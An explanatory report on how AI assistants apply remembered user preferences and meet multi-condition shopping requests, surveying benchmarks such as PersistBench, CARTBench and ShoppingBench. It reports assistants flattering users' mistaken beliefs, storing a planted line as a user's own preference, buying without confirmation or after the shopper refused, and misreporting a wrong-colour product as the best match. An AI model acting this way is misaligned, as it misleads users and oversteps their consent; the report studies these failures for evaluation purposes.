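The researchers also told the models which setting to use, so the models didn't have to remember it. The models then nearly always selected that setting, but did not always follow it. The hardest settings, such as giving short answers or asking several questions before acting, went against the models' habits. For the five hardest, the models selected the right setting 96% of the time, but only 59% of their replies followed it well. One model selected the option to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

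Checking the work before the user sees it helps with such failures. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 29 checks to test whether six models, working as coding assistants, followed corrections that users had already given. The models passed 31.6% of the checks with no record of the corrections, 42.5% with Mem0 and 55.0% with every rule in the context. Showing only the relevant rules made no real difference (54.0%). When the rules also stated where they applied and a checker tested the work against them, the models passed 70.1%.

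In a separate test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 56% of applicable preferences in travel planning without memory, 48% with Mem0 and 13% with TellOnce, the researchers' full system. With PGMem, another memory method, it broke 16%, which is too close to TellOnce's result to say which is better. In a second set of tasks, the violation rates were 100% without memory, 93% with Mem0, 82% with PGMem and 39% with TellOnce. The model did about as well on the tasks themselves in every case.

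TellOnce sends an answer back for revision if the answer breaks a rule. It limits the number of revisions and records any violation that remains. For Ana, a checker could look up the material of each recommended boot and return the answer if any contained leather.

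## Leaving a preference out where it does not apply

A checker that rejects every answer containing a leather boot helps Ana when she shops for herself. When she asks about hiking boots for her brother, the same checker wrongly applies her preference to him and rejects leather boots that might suit him.

Over-personalisation can also spoil answers to Ana's own questions. The assistant might mention her wide feet when she asks about winter tyres, at the start of every answer about clothes, or even in a letter it drafts to her employer.

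A stored preference can also do harm by causing an assistant to leave information out of an answer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested preferences such as "keep it brief", which assistants later applied to questions the user did not have in mind. The assistants left out information critical to a decision, mostly without telling the user. Two of the five models also every time saved a line planted by someone else as the user's own preference. After a preference was planted, two models picked an option for the user without explaining the trade-off in 80–95% of answers, compared with none when the memory was neutral.

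### When a preference is worth using

Suppose a stored preference has probability p of applying to the current request. Using it gains b if it applies and costs c if it does not, both compared with leaving it out. The assistant should use the preference when the expected gain, p × b, exceeds the expected cost, (1 − p) × c. That is the case when

p > c / (b + c)

For an allergy, b might be 100 and c might be 1, which gives a threshold of 1/101, or about 1%. If Ana were allergic to nuts and asked for a cake recipe for an office party, the assistant should leave out the nuts even if there were only a 5% chance that she would eat some of the cake. For a colour, b and c are about equal, so the threshold is about 50%.

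Here is the rule applied to her brother's boots, with invented numbers:

| Ana's preference | Chance it applies to his boots | b | c | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 10% | 1 | 1 | 50% | Leave it out |
| Wide fit | 15% | 5 | 5 | 50% | Leave it out and ask about his feet |
| No leather | 30% | 5 | 1 | 17% | Use it, or ask |

Ana's leather ban may apply even when she is shopping for her brother, because she may object to buying leather for anyone. Hiding leather boots also does him little harm if other good boots remain. If she had asked for "leather boots for my brother", there would be no chance that the ban applied, and the assistant should ignore it.

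Asking Ana first is better still if answering takes her little effort. Applying the ban without asking has an expected value of 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. If the assistant asks first, it applies the ban only when she wants it, which has an expected value of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Asking therefore adds 0.7, minus the effort of answering.

The harm from wrongly using a preference grows as the assistant repeats itself, and for private facts it can far exceed the benefit. If mentioning an illness does 1 unit of good when welcome and 100 units of harm when not, the assistant should mention it only if the chance that it is welcome is above about 99%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people judged answers to their own questions and rated the more aggressively personalised ones less favourably.

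### How often models use memories they should ignore

The rule helps only if the assistant can estimate p, and models often behave as if p were close to 1. Pulipaka and colleagues measured this with PersistBench. They call it cross-domain leakage when a memory from one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another.

The researchers searched for test cases that models would handle badly. One model wrote a set of memories and a question, three others answered, and a judge scored how badly the memories had distorted the answers. The researchers repeatedly varied the cases with the most distortion, then tested the most effective ones on three more models. They also added harmless memories for realism and had people check every case. The final set contained 200 cases of leakage, 200 of sycophancy and 100 in which the memory was useful.

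Each of 18 models answered every leakage and sycophancy case three times. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a model failed the case if any of its three answers scored 3 or more. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy.

These figures don't show how often assistants go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers chose cases that had caused failures. Scoring each case by the worst of three answers also raises the failure rate. A model that fails 53% of cases gives a bad answer between 22% of the time, if every case is equally risky, and 53% of the time, if the same cases fail every time. But the memories clearly caused the leakage, since swapping them at random between cases cut it to between a half and a twelfth of its original level.

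| Model | Failed: leakage | Failed: sycophancy | Failed: useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |

GPT-4o leaked little, perhaps because it made little use of memory. Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more but almost never missed a useful memory, so a model can avoid leakage without ignoring what it remembers about the user. As in Ana's case, models repeatedly applied the user's attributes to somebody else, with an average failure rate of 45% in cases of that type.

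A preference can also deserve some influence without controlling the answer. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, a different team from KnowAct's, built a benchmark called RPEval with three grades:

- Ignore means that the answer should be general. Someone who likes music with a strong rhythm does not want it in a list of sounds to fall asleep to.
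- Support means that the answer should include both general suggestions and ones based on the preference. If Ana asks what to look for in hiking boots, the assistant can give the usual advice and add a note on wide fits.
- Dominate means that the preference should determine the whole answer. If Ana asks for boots to buy for herself, every pair should be free of leather.

The test set has 953 pairs of a preference and a request. The researchers told the models to judge whether each preference applied, then asked them to choose a grade.

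| | Correct: ignore | Correct: support | Correct: dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

When requests involved several preferences at once, people graded all of them correctly for 73% of requests, and no model did so for more than 6%. The paper has only weak evidence for its claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences that do not apply. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model did worst of all on single preferences.

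The search that supplies the memories is partly at fault. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 questions for 20 users with long conversation histories. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Memory systems usually returned memories even when none were relevant. For other questions that only seemed related to the user's history, the search returned memories that closely resembled the question but should not have influenced the answer. The models then gave each word of memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the question.

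Adding memory lowered OP-Bench scores by 26–61%. GPT-4o-mini scored 83 out of 100 without memory, 56 with simple retrieval and 40 with MemU, a system that writes summaries of the user. But the comparison unfairly favours models without memory, because they have no memories to misuse. The repetition score is also crude because it penalises similar answers to related questions whatever the reason for the similarity. Even without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored only 72 on it.

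### When the facts are right but the setting is wrong

Some preferences suit the user but offend the person who receives the message. Yoon and colleagues gave models the profiles of ten invented users, with preferences such as jokes, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages for these users, such as a note to a tax official. Bold text is acceptable in such messages, but a joke is not. In one loan application, a model greeted the bank officer with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

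The researchers measured how often each model used the unsuitable preferences and how often it used the suitable ones. They then repeated the test with an added instruction to include what fits the task and leave out what doesn't.

| Model | Unsuitable used | Suitable used | Unsuitable used, with instruction | Suitable used, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
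| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

In Yoon and colleagues' results, all four models used suitable preferences about equally often, but their use of unsuitable ones ranged from 41% to 86%. The instruction also reduced misuse far more than proper use. These results don't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that models turn personalisation up or down as a whole instead of choosing between preferences. The cases were easy, though, because the researchers kept only those on which all three annotators agreed.

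Other situations call for more tact. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) created 200 users from over a million anonymised actions on Meta's social media, and GPT-5.5 filled in details of their lives. Five of the tasks test restraint. The models either read the user's full history or worked from their own notes on it, and Opus 4.8 searched the history as files. Higher scores mean more restraint.

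| Task | GPT-5.5, history | GPT-5.5, notes | Gemini 3.5 Flash, history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, notes | Opus 4.8, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question without personal details | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 87.3 |
| Avoid mentioning a sensitive event, such as a divorce | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 | 73.1 |
| Hold back once personal details are unwelcome or awkward | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 83.4 |
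| Stop repeating one interest in a social media feed | 76.0 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 61.3 |
| Stop repeating one preference in chat answers | 96.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 98.2 | 80.5 |

Jiang and colleagues warn of an "over-personalization tax", in which models that get better at using personal context may also overuse it. The effect of memory depended on the model. On the first three tasks, notes made GPT-5.5 less restrained and Gemini more restrained. Gemini leaked private information in 36.6% of the sensitive cases with the full history and 6.5% with notes. When the researchers swapped the two models' notes, both models did better with the ones GPT-5.5 had written, so performance depended on the content of the notes as well as the model reading them.

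In a separate task on expired preferences, GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated preference in 26% of cases when using its own notes and in 51% when using Mem0. A search can find an old plan to take a cruise because it matches the question, even though the cruise is over.

### When a memory becomes a reason to agree

Models did worst on PersistBench's sycophancy tests, which paired neutral questions with stored memories of the user's beliefs, identity or claimed expertise. If Ana asks whether canvas keeps out rain, her opinion that it does adds nothing to a correct answer, so under the threshold rule b is 0 and the threshold is 100%. The assistant can use the memory to explain the facts in a way she will follow, but not to determine what the facts are.

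In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at Writer, which sells AI to businesses, looked for the cause. For each of 598 questions on science, medicine and morals, they generated an earlier conversation in which the user expressed a mistaken view. They then counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's mistake.

On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the earlier conversation. When a memory system replaced the conversation, it switched 18.1% of the time with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. On science and medicine questions, the effect was much smaller, and GPT-5.2 never switched more than 3.7% of the time.

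Mem0 mostly stored what the user had said and dropped the assistant's reply. Even if the assistant had told Ana that canvas lets water in, the record might still read "believes canvas boots are waterproof". Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistake (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake.

The way the conversation was presented also affected the models' answers. They changed their answers to 21.4% of moral questions when the researchers introduced the full conversation as memories, compared with 12.6% when it came with a minimal prompt.

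Bensal and colleagues then tried three changes to Mem0:

| Version | Switched: moral | Switched: science and medicine | Correct on a test of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or mistakes | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides instead of extracted facts | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

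The summary worked best, but it had no way to update old claims, so it would probably get worse as conversations accumulated. The researchers included the assistant's replies by labelling them as the user's words, so Mem0 often recorded the mistake and its correction as one confused opinion.

The test probably exaggerates the danger. Mem0 supplied only one or two memories per moral question, and they came from a conversation about the same mistake. In a real record, the belief would be one entry among dozens. There is also some evidence from real users. Columbia Journalism Review reports that researchers at MIT and Penn State studied 38 people's conversations with several models and found that memory made the models more sycophantic. The models also reflected users' political views back to them, for example in a news update. The researchers call this perspective sycophancy.

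### What each remedy costs

Any remedy that makes an assistant use memory less can also make it miss a preference that matters. Some tests measured both effects:

| Remedy | Test | Memories wrongly used | Useful memories missed | Worth it if c is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on only memories very similar to the request | PersistBench | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% | 1.5 × b |
| Have a separate model choose the memories | PersistBench | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% | 0.4 × b |
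| Instruct the model to be selective (Gemini 3 Pro) | BenchPreS | 86.5% → 12.8% | 11.3% → 15.1% | 0.05 × b |
| Instruct the model to be selective (GPT-5.2) | BenchPreS | 41.0% → 21.5% | 12.7% → 13.5% | 0.04 × b |

The last column assumes that requests where memory helps are as common as requests where it hurts. For example, the similarity filter prevents 50 wrong uses per hundred and causes 77 misses, so it is worth using only if 50 × c is more than 77 × b. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the column shows which preferences an assistant should never filter. For an allergy, c is 0.01 × b, so none of the four filters would be worth using. An assistant should always put allergies in the context and filter the other preferences.

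The similarity filter did badly because a relevant memory can look nothing like the request, as with the hay fever and the picnic, and an irrelevant one can look very similar, as Ana's leather ban does when she asks about her brother's boots. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small filter, MemGate, to judge each memory against the request. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%, and the score on a test of long-term memory rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. The questions in that test are about facts in the history, so it doesn't show whether MemGate would let through an allergy that the request never mentions. Bensal and colleagues' recall test has the same limit.

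RPEval's remedy, RP-Reasoner, infers what the user meant from how she worded her request. For each possible use of a preference, a model writes the request the user would have made if she had intended that use. It ranks the uses by how closely these requests match the real one and by how plausible each use is for this user, then picks the use with the best combined rank. If Ana had wanted boots to her own taste, she probably wouldn't have written "for my brother", so RP-Reasoner should ignore her preference for brown.

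When a request involved several preferences, RP-Reasoner handled all of them correctly 24.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the best alternative. It missed useful preferences slightly more often than the other methods did. Feng and colleagues also say that it fixed about 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant. But their models handled every preference correctly in 48% of those cases with an ordinary prompt, and in 73% with RP-Reasoner.

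In the same cases, a reminder to judge relevance lowered the figure from 48% to 13%, although a similar instruction had worked well for Yoon and colleagues. Perhaps telling a model to be selective is enough when the mistake is obvious, such as a joke in a tax letter, but not when the preference almost fits. Developers should test such an instruction before relying on it.

Separating memories by topic is another option. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) found that it reduced leakage in almost all models, but failed when a memory's topic was unclear. In one case, the system filed a friend's stroke under the user's own health. The system can also fail to find a misfiled memory when it is needed. Topics wouldn't help with Ana's brother, because his boots and hers both belong under footwear, but the scope field in her record would, because it names the person.

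Users can also say what they don't want the assistant to use. An assistant that follows the instruction exactly will still use every preference it should, but the best score on PersonaMem-v3's task of holding back preferences was 83.4. A narrow instruction such as "don't use my shoe size for other people" is safer than turning memory off, because the assistant still knows Ana's size when she shops for herself. But the assistant then has to use the preference only where it applies, and Li and colleagues found that even the best memory system they tested, an ordinary file of notes, failed to do that.

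## Meeting every condition of one request

Suppose the assistant has kept Ana's preferences apart from her brother's and has the right ones in its context. For her trip in May, one product has to meet eight conditions. It must be a pair of hiking boots that costs at most $150 with delivery, contains no leather, is waterproof, comes in a wide fit and in her length, is in stock, and will arrive before she leaves. She would prefer brown but would accept another color.

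### Why eight conditions are harder than one

If an assistant gets each of eight conditions right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all eight right about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). About one recommendation in three therefore misses at least one condition. To get all eight right 95% of the time, the assistant would need to get each one right about 99.4% of the time.

In practice, mistakes on different conditions aren't independent. If an assistant meets each of eight conditions in 95% of its answers, the share of answers that meet all eight could be as low as 60%, if no answer contains more than one mistake, or as high as 95%, if the mistakes always occur together.

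Mistakes often occur together because they share a cause. An assistant that reads the page for the wrong boot may get the width, material and price all wrong. In EComAgentBench, where a task has ten requirements on average, GPT-5.4 met 81.0% of the requirements. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have found a fully suitable product in about 12% of tasks, but Du and colleagues marked 47.0% of tasks as correct.

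Each extra condition also leaves fewer options. Imagine a shop with 400 women's hiking boots. Half cost $150 or less, 30% contain no leather, 60% are waterproof and 20% come in a wide fit. If these features were unrelated, about seven boots would have all four. But waterproofing raises the price, and a maker may offer wide fits only in its leather boots, so the real number could be zero.

### From a list of conditions to a checked product

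An assistant can handle such a request in six steps:

1. List every condition, including those in the user's record and those she only implied.
2. Mark each one as hard or soft, and note whether she confirmed it.
3. Search broadly, using the shop's own filters where they exist.
4. Check each remaining product against each hard condition, and keep the evidence.
5. If nothing passes, work out which conditions stand in the way.
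6. Ask the user which condition she would relax, or tell her plainly that nothing fits.

Some evidence supports making the list before searching. In *Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 attempted 200 shopping tasks that depended on preferences in old conversations. It succeeded in 52.5% when it identified preferences and shopped in a single stage, and in 64.5% when it identified the preferences first. Nearly all the gain came from requests for several products, where success rose from 32% to 54%. When a simulated user also pointed out which preferences were wrong or missing, overall success rose to 70.0%. Reading the list back to Ana may therefore be worth the trouble when she wants several things.

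The fourth step needs a strict rule about evidence. *MMShopBench* (2026) instructs its judge to count a product as suitable only if its title, listing or pictures clearly support every mandatory attribute. An assistant could apply the same rule before recommending anything.

Each check has three possible results (met, not met or unknown) because the evidence may be missing. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) let its judge answer "Unable to Determine", but the tested models had to mark each requirement as met or not met. That format pushes a model to answer yes or no even when the product page lacks the information. The shopping agent's prompt in *RealWorldShop* handles missing information better because it tells the agent to state its uncertainty, ask for what is missing and never invent an attribute.

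### When no boot meets every condition

Suppose the wide version of boot B has sold out, and the search returns four other pairs. All come in Ana's length and would arrive in time.

| Boot | Price with delivery | Leather | Keeps water out | Wide fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | $138 | None | Yes | No |
| D | $164 | None | Yes | Yes |
| E | $129 | Suede trim | Yes | Yes |
| F | $119 | None | The listing doesn't say | Yes |

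Boot F is the only one that might pass, so the assistant should look it up on the maker's site. Suppose the site describes the fabric as resistant to light showers. That isn't enough for a wet trip, so every boot now fails exactly one condition.

This still doesn't prove that no suitable boot exists. The assistant should try other search terms and other shops before it reports a conflict. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked for plain, casual men's sandals in a colour called "twist". GPT-4.1 looked at ten pairs and found none in that colour, although the catalogue contained one. It settled on black as a neutral substitute and told the user that the black pair was the best match, without mentioning that the colour was wrong.

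If a wider search finds nothing for Ana either, the assistant can work out what each compromise would cost her:

| Condition to relax | Boot it lets in | What Ana gives up | Where the condition came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | D | $14 | She stated it |
| No leather | E | Her ban, at least for the trim | She stated it |
| Wide fit | C | Comfort on every day of the trip | Inferred from her tight shoes |
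| Waterproof | F | Dry feet | Inferred from "wet trip" |

Dropping the inferred conditions would do the most to spoil Ana's walk, even though she never asked for them. Spending an extra $14 is the smallest sacrifice, though only she can say whether she has it. Whether suede is acceptable depends on why she avoids leather, which the assistant doesn't know.

It could write: "I couldn't find a waterproof, leather-free boot in a wide fit for $150 or less. One pair meets everything else but costs $164 with delivery. Another costs $129 but has suede trim. Would either work for you?" Ana can then make an informed choice, and her answer about the second pair will show whether her ban on leather covers suede trim. If she rejects both pairs, the assistant should say it found nothing suitable and offer to keep looking. Tou and colleagues' instructions allow this by letting a model return an empty answer.

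Some requests contain conditions that conflict in ways a search cannot resolve. In an example from Tou and colleagues, a shopper wants a combination microwave that works with stainless-steel baking pans, but metal in a microwave can cause electrical arcing. GPT-5's answer included a warning that metal pans were safe only in the oven and grill modes, while ChatGPT's deep research tool recommended a microwave without that warning. On 48 questions with similar hidden dangers, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 35.4% and human experts to 77.1%.

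### Good compliance and weaker advice in CARTBench

Checking and advising are difficult even when a model doesn't have to search. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 169 cases from real commercial shopping requests in 17 areas of retail. Experts picked cases in which needs affect each other, change, expire or remain unknown. In one case, the deadline for a gift has passed, everything must fit into one bag, and the assistant knows neither the hospital's list nor the feeding plan.

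Each model received the dated conversation, the current time, records of available products and four general principles of good advice. It couldn't browse the web. Experts wrote 1,328 criteria, about eight per case, which the models never saw. They sorted the criteria into three groups:

- Core criteria cover what every acceptable reply has to do, such as meeting the requirements, leaving unknowns open and making only claims that the product records support.
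- Excellence criteria reward further help with the decision, such as comparisons, priorities and advice that depends on a fact the user has yet to check.
- Safety criteria cover risks specific to the case.

These are averages over three runs. The first two columns of figures each cover one part of Core:

| Model | Requirements met | Unknowns left open | All Core criteria | Excellence criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
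| GPT-6.1-Sol | 97.0% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.6% | 93.1% | 91.0% | 36.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 93.6% | 87.5% | 89.3% | 37.2% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 93.8% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 39.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 93.4% | 91.7% | 88.8% | 26.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 92.4% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (run locally) | 87.6% | 78.6% | 80.3% | 18.9% |
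| Qwen3.5-122B (run locally) | 85.3% | 65.7% | 71.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (run locally) | 81.7% | 67.1% | 68.9% | 21.1% |

All seven commercial models met more than 90% of the requirements, but only three exceeded 90% on Core as a whole. No model exceeded 45% on Excellence. GPT-6.1-Sol had the best Core score and passed every Safety criterion, but ranked second to last among the commercial models on Excellence. A model can follow Ana's conditions carefully and still give her little help choosing between boots D and E.

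The percentages are for single criteria, so they don't show how often a reply meets all of them. If each case had six Core criteria and mistakes were independent, GPT-6.1-Sol's 95.9% would mean that about 78% of its replies met all six.

The Excellence scores are harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues report no human baseline, and a good reply can lose marks for omitting a comparison that the experts happened to want. The experts also took their principles from replies that had led to completed orders, so the criteria may partly reward qualities that lead to sales.

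### Claims without evidence

Dai and colleagues assigned one main cause to each Core failure, with help from an AI model. The right-hand column gives invented examples for Ana.

| Cause | Share of Core failures | What it could look like for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported product claim | 30.8% | The assistant calls a boot waterproof, but the record doesn't mention water |
| Unjustified claim of suitability | 22.1% | It reads "roomy toe box" and promises that the boot will fit her |
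| Missing decisive check | 11.8% | It never suggests that she confirm the width |
| Evidence from the wrong product | 10.0% | It quotes the weight of the men's version |
| Need settled too early | 6.3% | It assumes that she wants a high ankle |
| Broken constraint or priority | 3.3% | It recommends a boot that it knows contains leather |

Five other categories, including unclear cases, make up the rest. Models seldom broke a condition outright. Far more often, they stated that a product met a condition when the product record didn't show it. A checker has to read the record as well as the assistant's answer to catch this, because the answer describes the boot as waterproof.

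The shares pool all ten models, so the weaker local models influence them more because they failed more often. Failures also varied with the situation. When the user had updated a requirement, 29.2% of replies contained an unsupported product claim, the highest rate in any situation. When the user had switched to another task, 24.5% of replies misused something from the conversation, for example by confusing whose need it was or whether it still applied. An assistant could easily make that mistake when Ana moves from her own boots to her brother's.

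Among replies that passed all the checks of user needs and evidence that the judges could settle, 13.0% still failed a check of whether the plan was workable (95% interval 8.1% to 18.4%). For example, an assistant might tell Ana to exchange the boots if they pinch, although she leaves two days after they arrive.

### Four tests of finding the product

CARTBench gave the models the product records, but in the next four tests they had to find the product themselves. Of these, *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the task closest to telling similar pairs of boots apart. It uses real products from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and each small category contains about 120 very similar items, only one of which is correct.

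| Test | Task | What counts as success | Result | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShoppingComp | Find every suitable product on the open web, with 1–15 conditions | The product is on a list that people verified | GPT-5.2: 17.8% | Keeping products that meet only some conditions |
| ShoppingBench | Find one or more products among 2.5 million, sometimes with vouchers and a budget | Every product matches the target's features, and any shop or budget rule holds | GPT-4.1: 48.2% | Missing or wrong attributes |
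| ShopSimulator | Pick one product from many near-copies, sometimes after questioning the shopper | The product matches the target in every respect | GPT-5: 32.7% | Missing attributes and options, and buying without confirming details |
| Shopping Companion | Find preferences in old chats, then a product or a bundle | Any product that meets every condition | GPT-5: 64.5% | Attributes that the model never checked |

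The results are for the best general-purpose model in each test, and newer models have replaced all of them. ShoppingComp's figure is an F1 score, which combines the share of recommended products that were correct (13.5%) with the share of correct products that the model found (26.0%). The other three figures are shares of tasks.

The main errors are similar in that the models often stopped at a product that looked right. In ShoppingBench, opening a product's details page was associated with success in every type of task, though that doesn't prove that opening more pages would help. In ShopSimulator, nearly 80% of Claude 4 Sonnet's purchasing errors came from buying without confirming the details or after the shopper had said no. Stopping at a product that looks right is also how assistants come to make unsupported claims like those in CARTBench.

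ShopSimulator also shows models confusing hard and soft conditions. In 56% of Claude 4 Sonnet's failures on tasks with a user profile, the model overlooked part of the profile. In 36%, it read too much into the profile, for example by treating a general preference as a strict requirement and ruling out suitable products.

Training can reduce such errors. It raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 18.0% to 48.7% on ShoppingBench and from 25.0% to 63.5% on Shopping Companion, close to the best large model in each case. For Shopping Companion, Yu and colleagues rewarded the model for useful searches and product checks as well as for the final answer. Both trained versions practiced on tasks built the same way as the test tasks, so they might improve less in an unfamiliar shop.

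### Why the success rates differ so much

The choice of model explains little of the spread in these scores. GPT-5 scored 17.2% on ShoppingComp, 32.7% on ShopSimulator and 64.5% on Shopping Companion. GPT-4.1 scored 26.0% on ShopSimulator, 48.2% on ShoppingBench and 51.0% on Shopping Companion.

ShoppingComp is hard partly because it excludes questions that most of the tested systems could answer and questions with more than ten suitable products. Of its 145 questions, 115 have at least four conditions. A model also has to find every suitable product, while Ana needs only one pair of boots. Human experts scored 30.0%, and only 38.5% of the products they chose were on the verified list. Either the experts made many mistakes or the list leaves out some good products.

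The more conditions a request has, the less likely a product is to meet them all. The products that GPT-5.2 recommended in ShoppingComp met 52% of the requirements on average, but only 13.5% of the products were on the list. If a question had six requirements and failures were independent, 2% of products would meet them all. The real figure is higher partly because some questions have fewer requirements, and probably also because failures cluster in the worst products.

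In Shopping Companion, GPT-5 succeeded in 75% of single-product tasks, which involve 2.1 preferences on average. If success depended only on the number of preferences, and mistakes were independent, GPT-5 would succeed in about 46% of bundles, which involve 5.6 preferences on average. It actually succeeded in 54%. The same calculation predicts 52% for GPT-4.1, which succeeded in only 24%. Bundles also require the model to keep to a budget, reach a voucher's minimum and buy everything from one shop, and GPT-4.1 presumably had trouble with these extra requirements. Evaluators therefore can't use an assistant's score on simple requests to predict how it will handle complicated ones.

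Scores also depend on how a benchmark defines success. Shopping Companion accepts any product that meets every condition, while ShopSimulator accepts only the intended product, although its annotators checked that no similar product fully met the request. On ShopSimulator, GPT-5 scored 40.8% with complete instructions and no profile, but 24.1% when it had to question the shopper and use a profile. CoShop is harder still in one way, because its simulated shoppers don't yet know some of their own preferences.

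Shopping Companion's rule is the most sensible for someone building an assistant for Ana. She wants boots that meet all her conditions, and she doesn't care whether they're the pair a researcher had in mind.

### What OpenAI reports about ChatGPT

OpenAI launched a shopping research feature in ChatGPT in November 2025, using a version of GPT-5 mini that it had trained for shopping. The feature asks about budget and needs, searches the web for several minutes and writes a buyer's guide. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) says the company tested the feature on difficult requests with many constraints, and defines product accuracy as the percentage of products in each answer that meet the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material.

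The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a shopping agent that researches and compares products* reports that shopping research scored highest, at 64%, followed by GPT-5-Thinking at 56%, GPT-5-Thinking-mini at 52% and ordinary ChatGPT Search at 37%.

About a third of the products that shopping research recommended failed at least one requirement. If a guide lists five products and failures are independent, all five meet the requirements only 11% of the time, so users can't assume that every product in the guide does.

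The 64% is much higher than any result in ShoppingComp, where 17.7% of the products from ChatGPT's deep research tool were on the verified list. But the two figures are for different ChatGPT features, and the tests used different questions and marking. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of requests or the number of constraints in each, so outsiders can't tell how hard its test was. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a later update with comparison tables and product data direct from shops, but gives no new accuracy figure.

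OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* warns that ChatGPT can misjudge how firm a preference is. In the page's example, ChatGPT leaves clown costumes out of a search for dog costumes because the user dislikes clowns, although the user might have accepted one. The page also advises users to check that a product meets their needs and to confirm the final price, including shipping, with the seller.

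### What is known about Amazon's assistant

Amazon renamed its shopping assistant, Rufus, as Alexa for Shopping in the United States in May 2026. Constantin's *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that more than 400 million people used it in a year. Its features suit requests like Ana's. AiSeek's *Amazon、日本で買い物AIの名称を刷新 過去90日の価格履歴も確認可能に* (2026) reports that the assistant can search within a budget and write a buying guide around the shopper's conditions. Shoppers can also view, correct and delete the information it has about their family, pets, interests and diet.

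A figure comparable to OpenAI's 64% is hard to find for Amazon. The most direct evidence is an internal Amazon document, reported by Reuters and cited in Le Recul's *Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix* (2026). According to the document, many of Rufus's answers were wrong or incomplete, and customers lacked the expertise to notice. The quoted passage gives no error rate. If the assistant wrongly tells Ana that a boot is waterproof, she is unlikely to find out until she wears it in the rain.

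Le Recul, a French site that tests AI products, also points out that the assistant compares only what Amazon sells. It may correctly report that no boot on Amazon meets all of Ana's conditions, even though another shop has one in stock. The site's test covered prices and discounts, so it doesn't show how well the assistant handles several conditions at once.

Outside tests of other assistants suggest that product facts are a common weakness. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports on a study by Product.ai, which put 220 shopping questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. The study found a repeatable factual conflict on 86% of the questions. Product.ai's business is checking product claims, so it benefits from this result. Two assistants can also give different prices because they looked at different shops.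 A conflict over whether a boot contains leather would be more serious, because at least one assistant would be giving Ana the wrong answer about a hard constraint.

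## Scoring preference fidelity with test sets, judges and simulated users

The shopping tests gave very different scores partly because their designs differed. The designer of a preference fidelity test has to decide what the user really wants, what to count, who marks the answers and who plays the user. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two good assistants.

### What the answer key contains

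A grader can only compare an answer with a statement of what the user wants. In tests such as KnowAct, the users are invented, so the statement is exact but no real person holds the preference. CoShop instead used past purchases, which may include mistakes. Researchers can also have a model extract preferences from real conversations.

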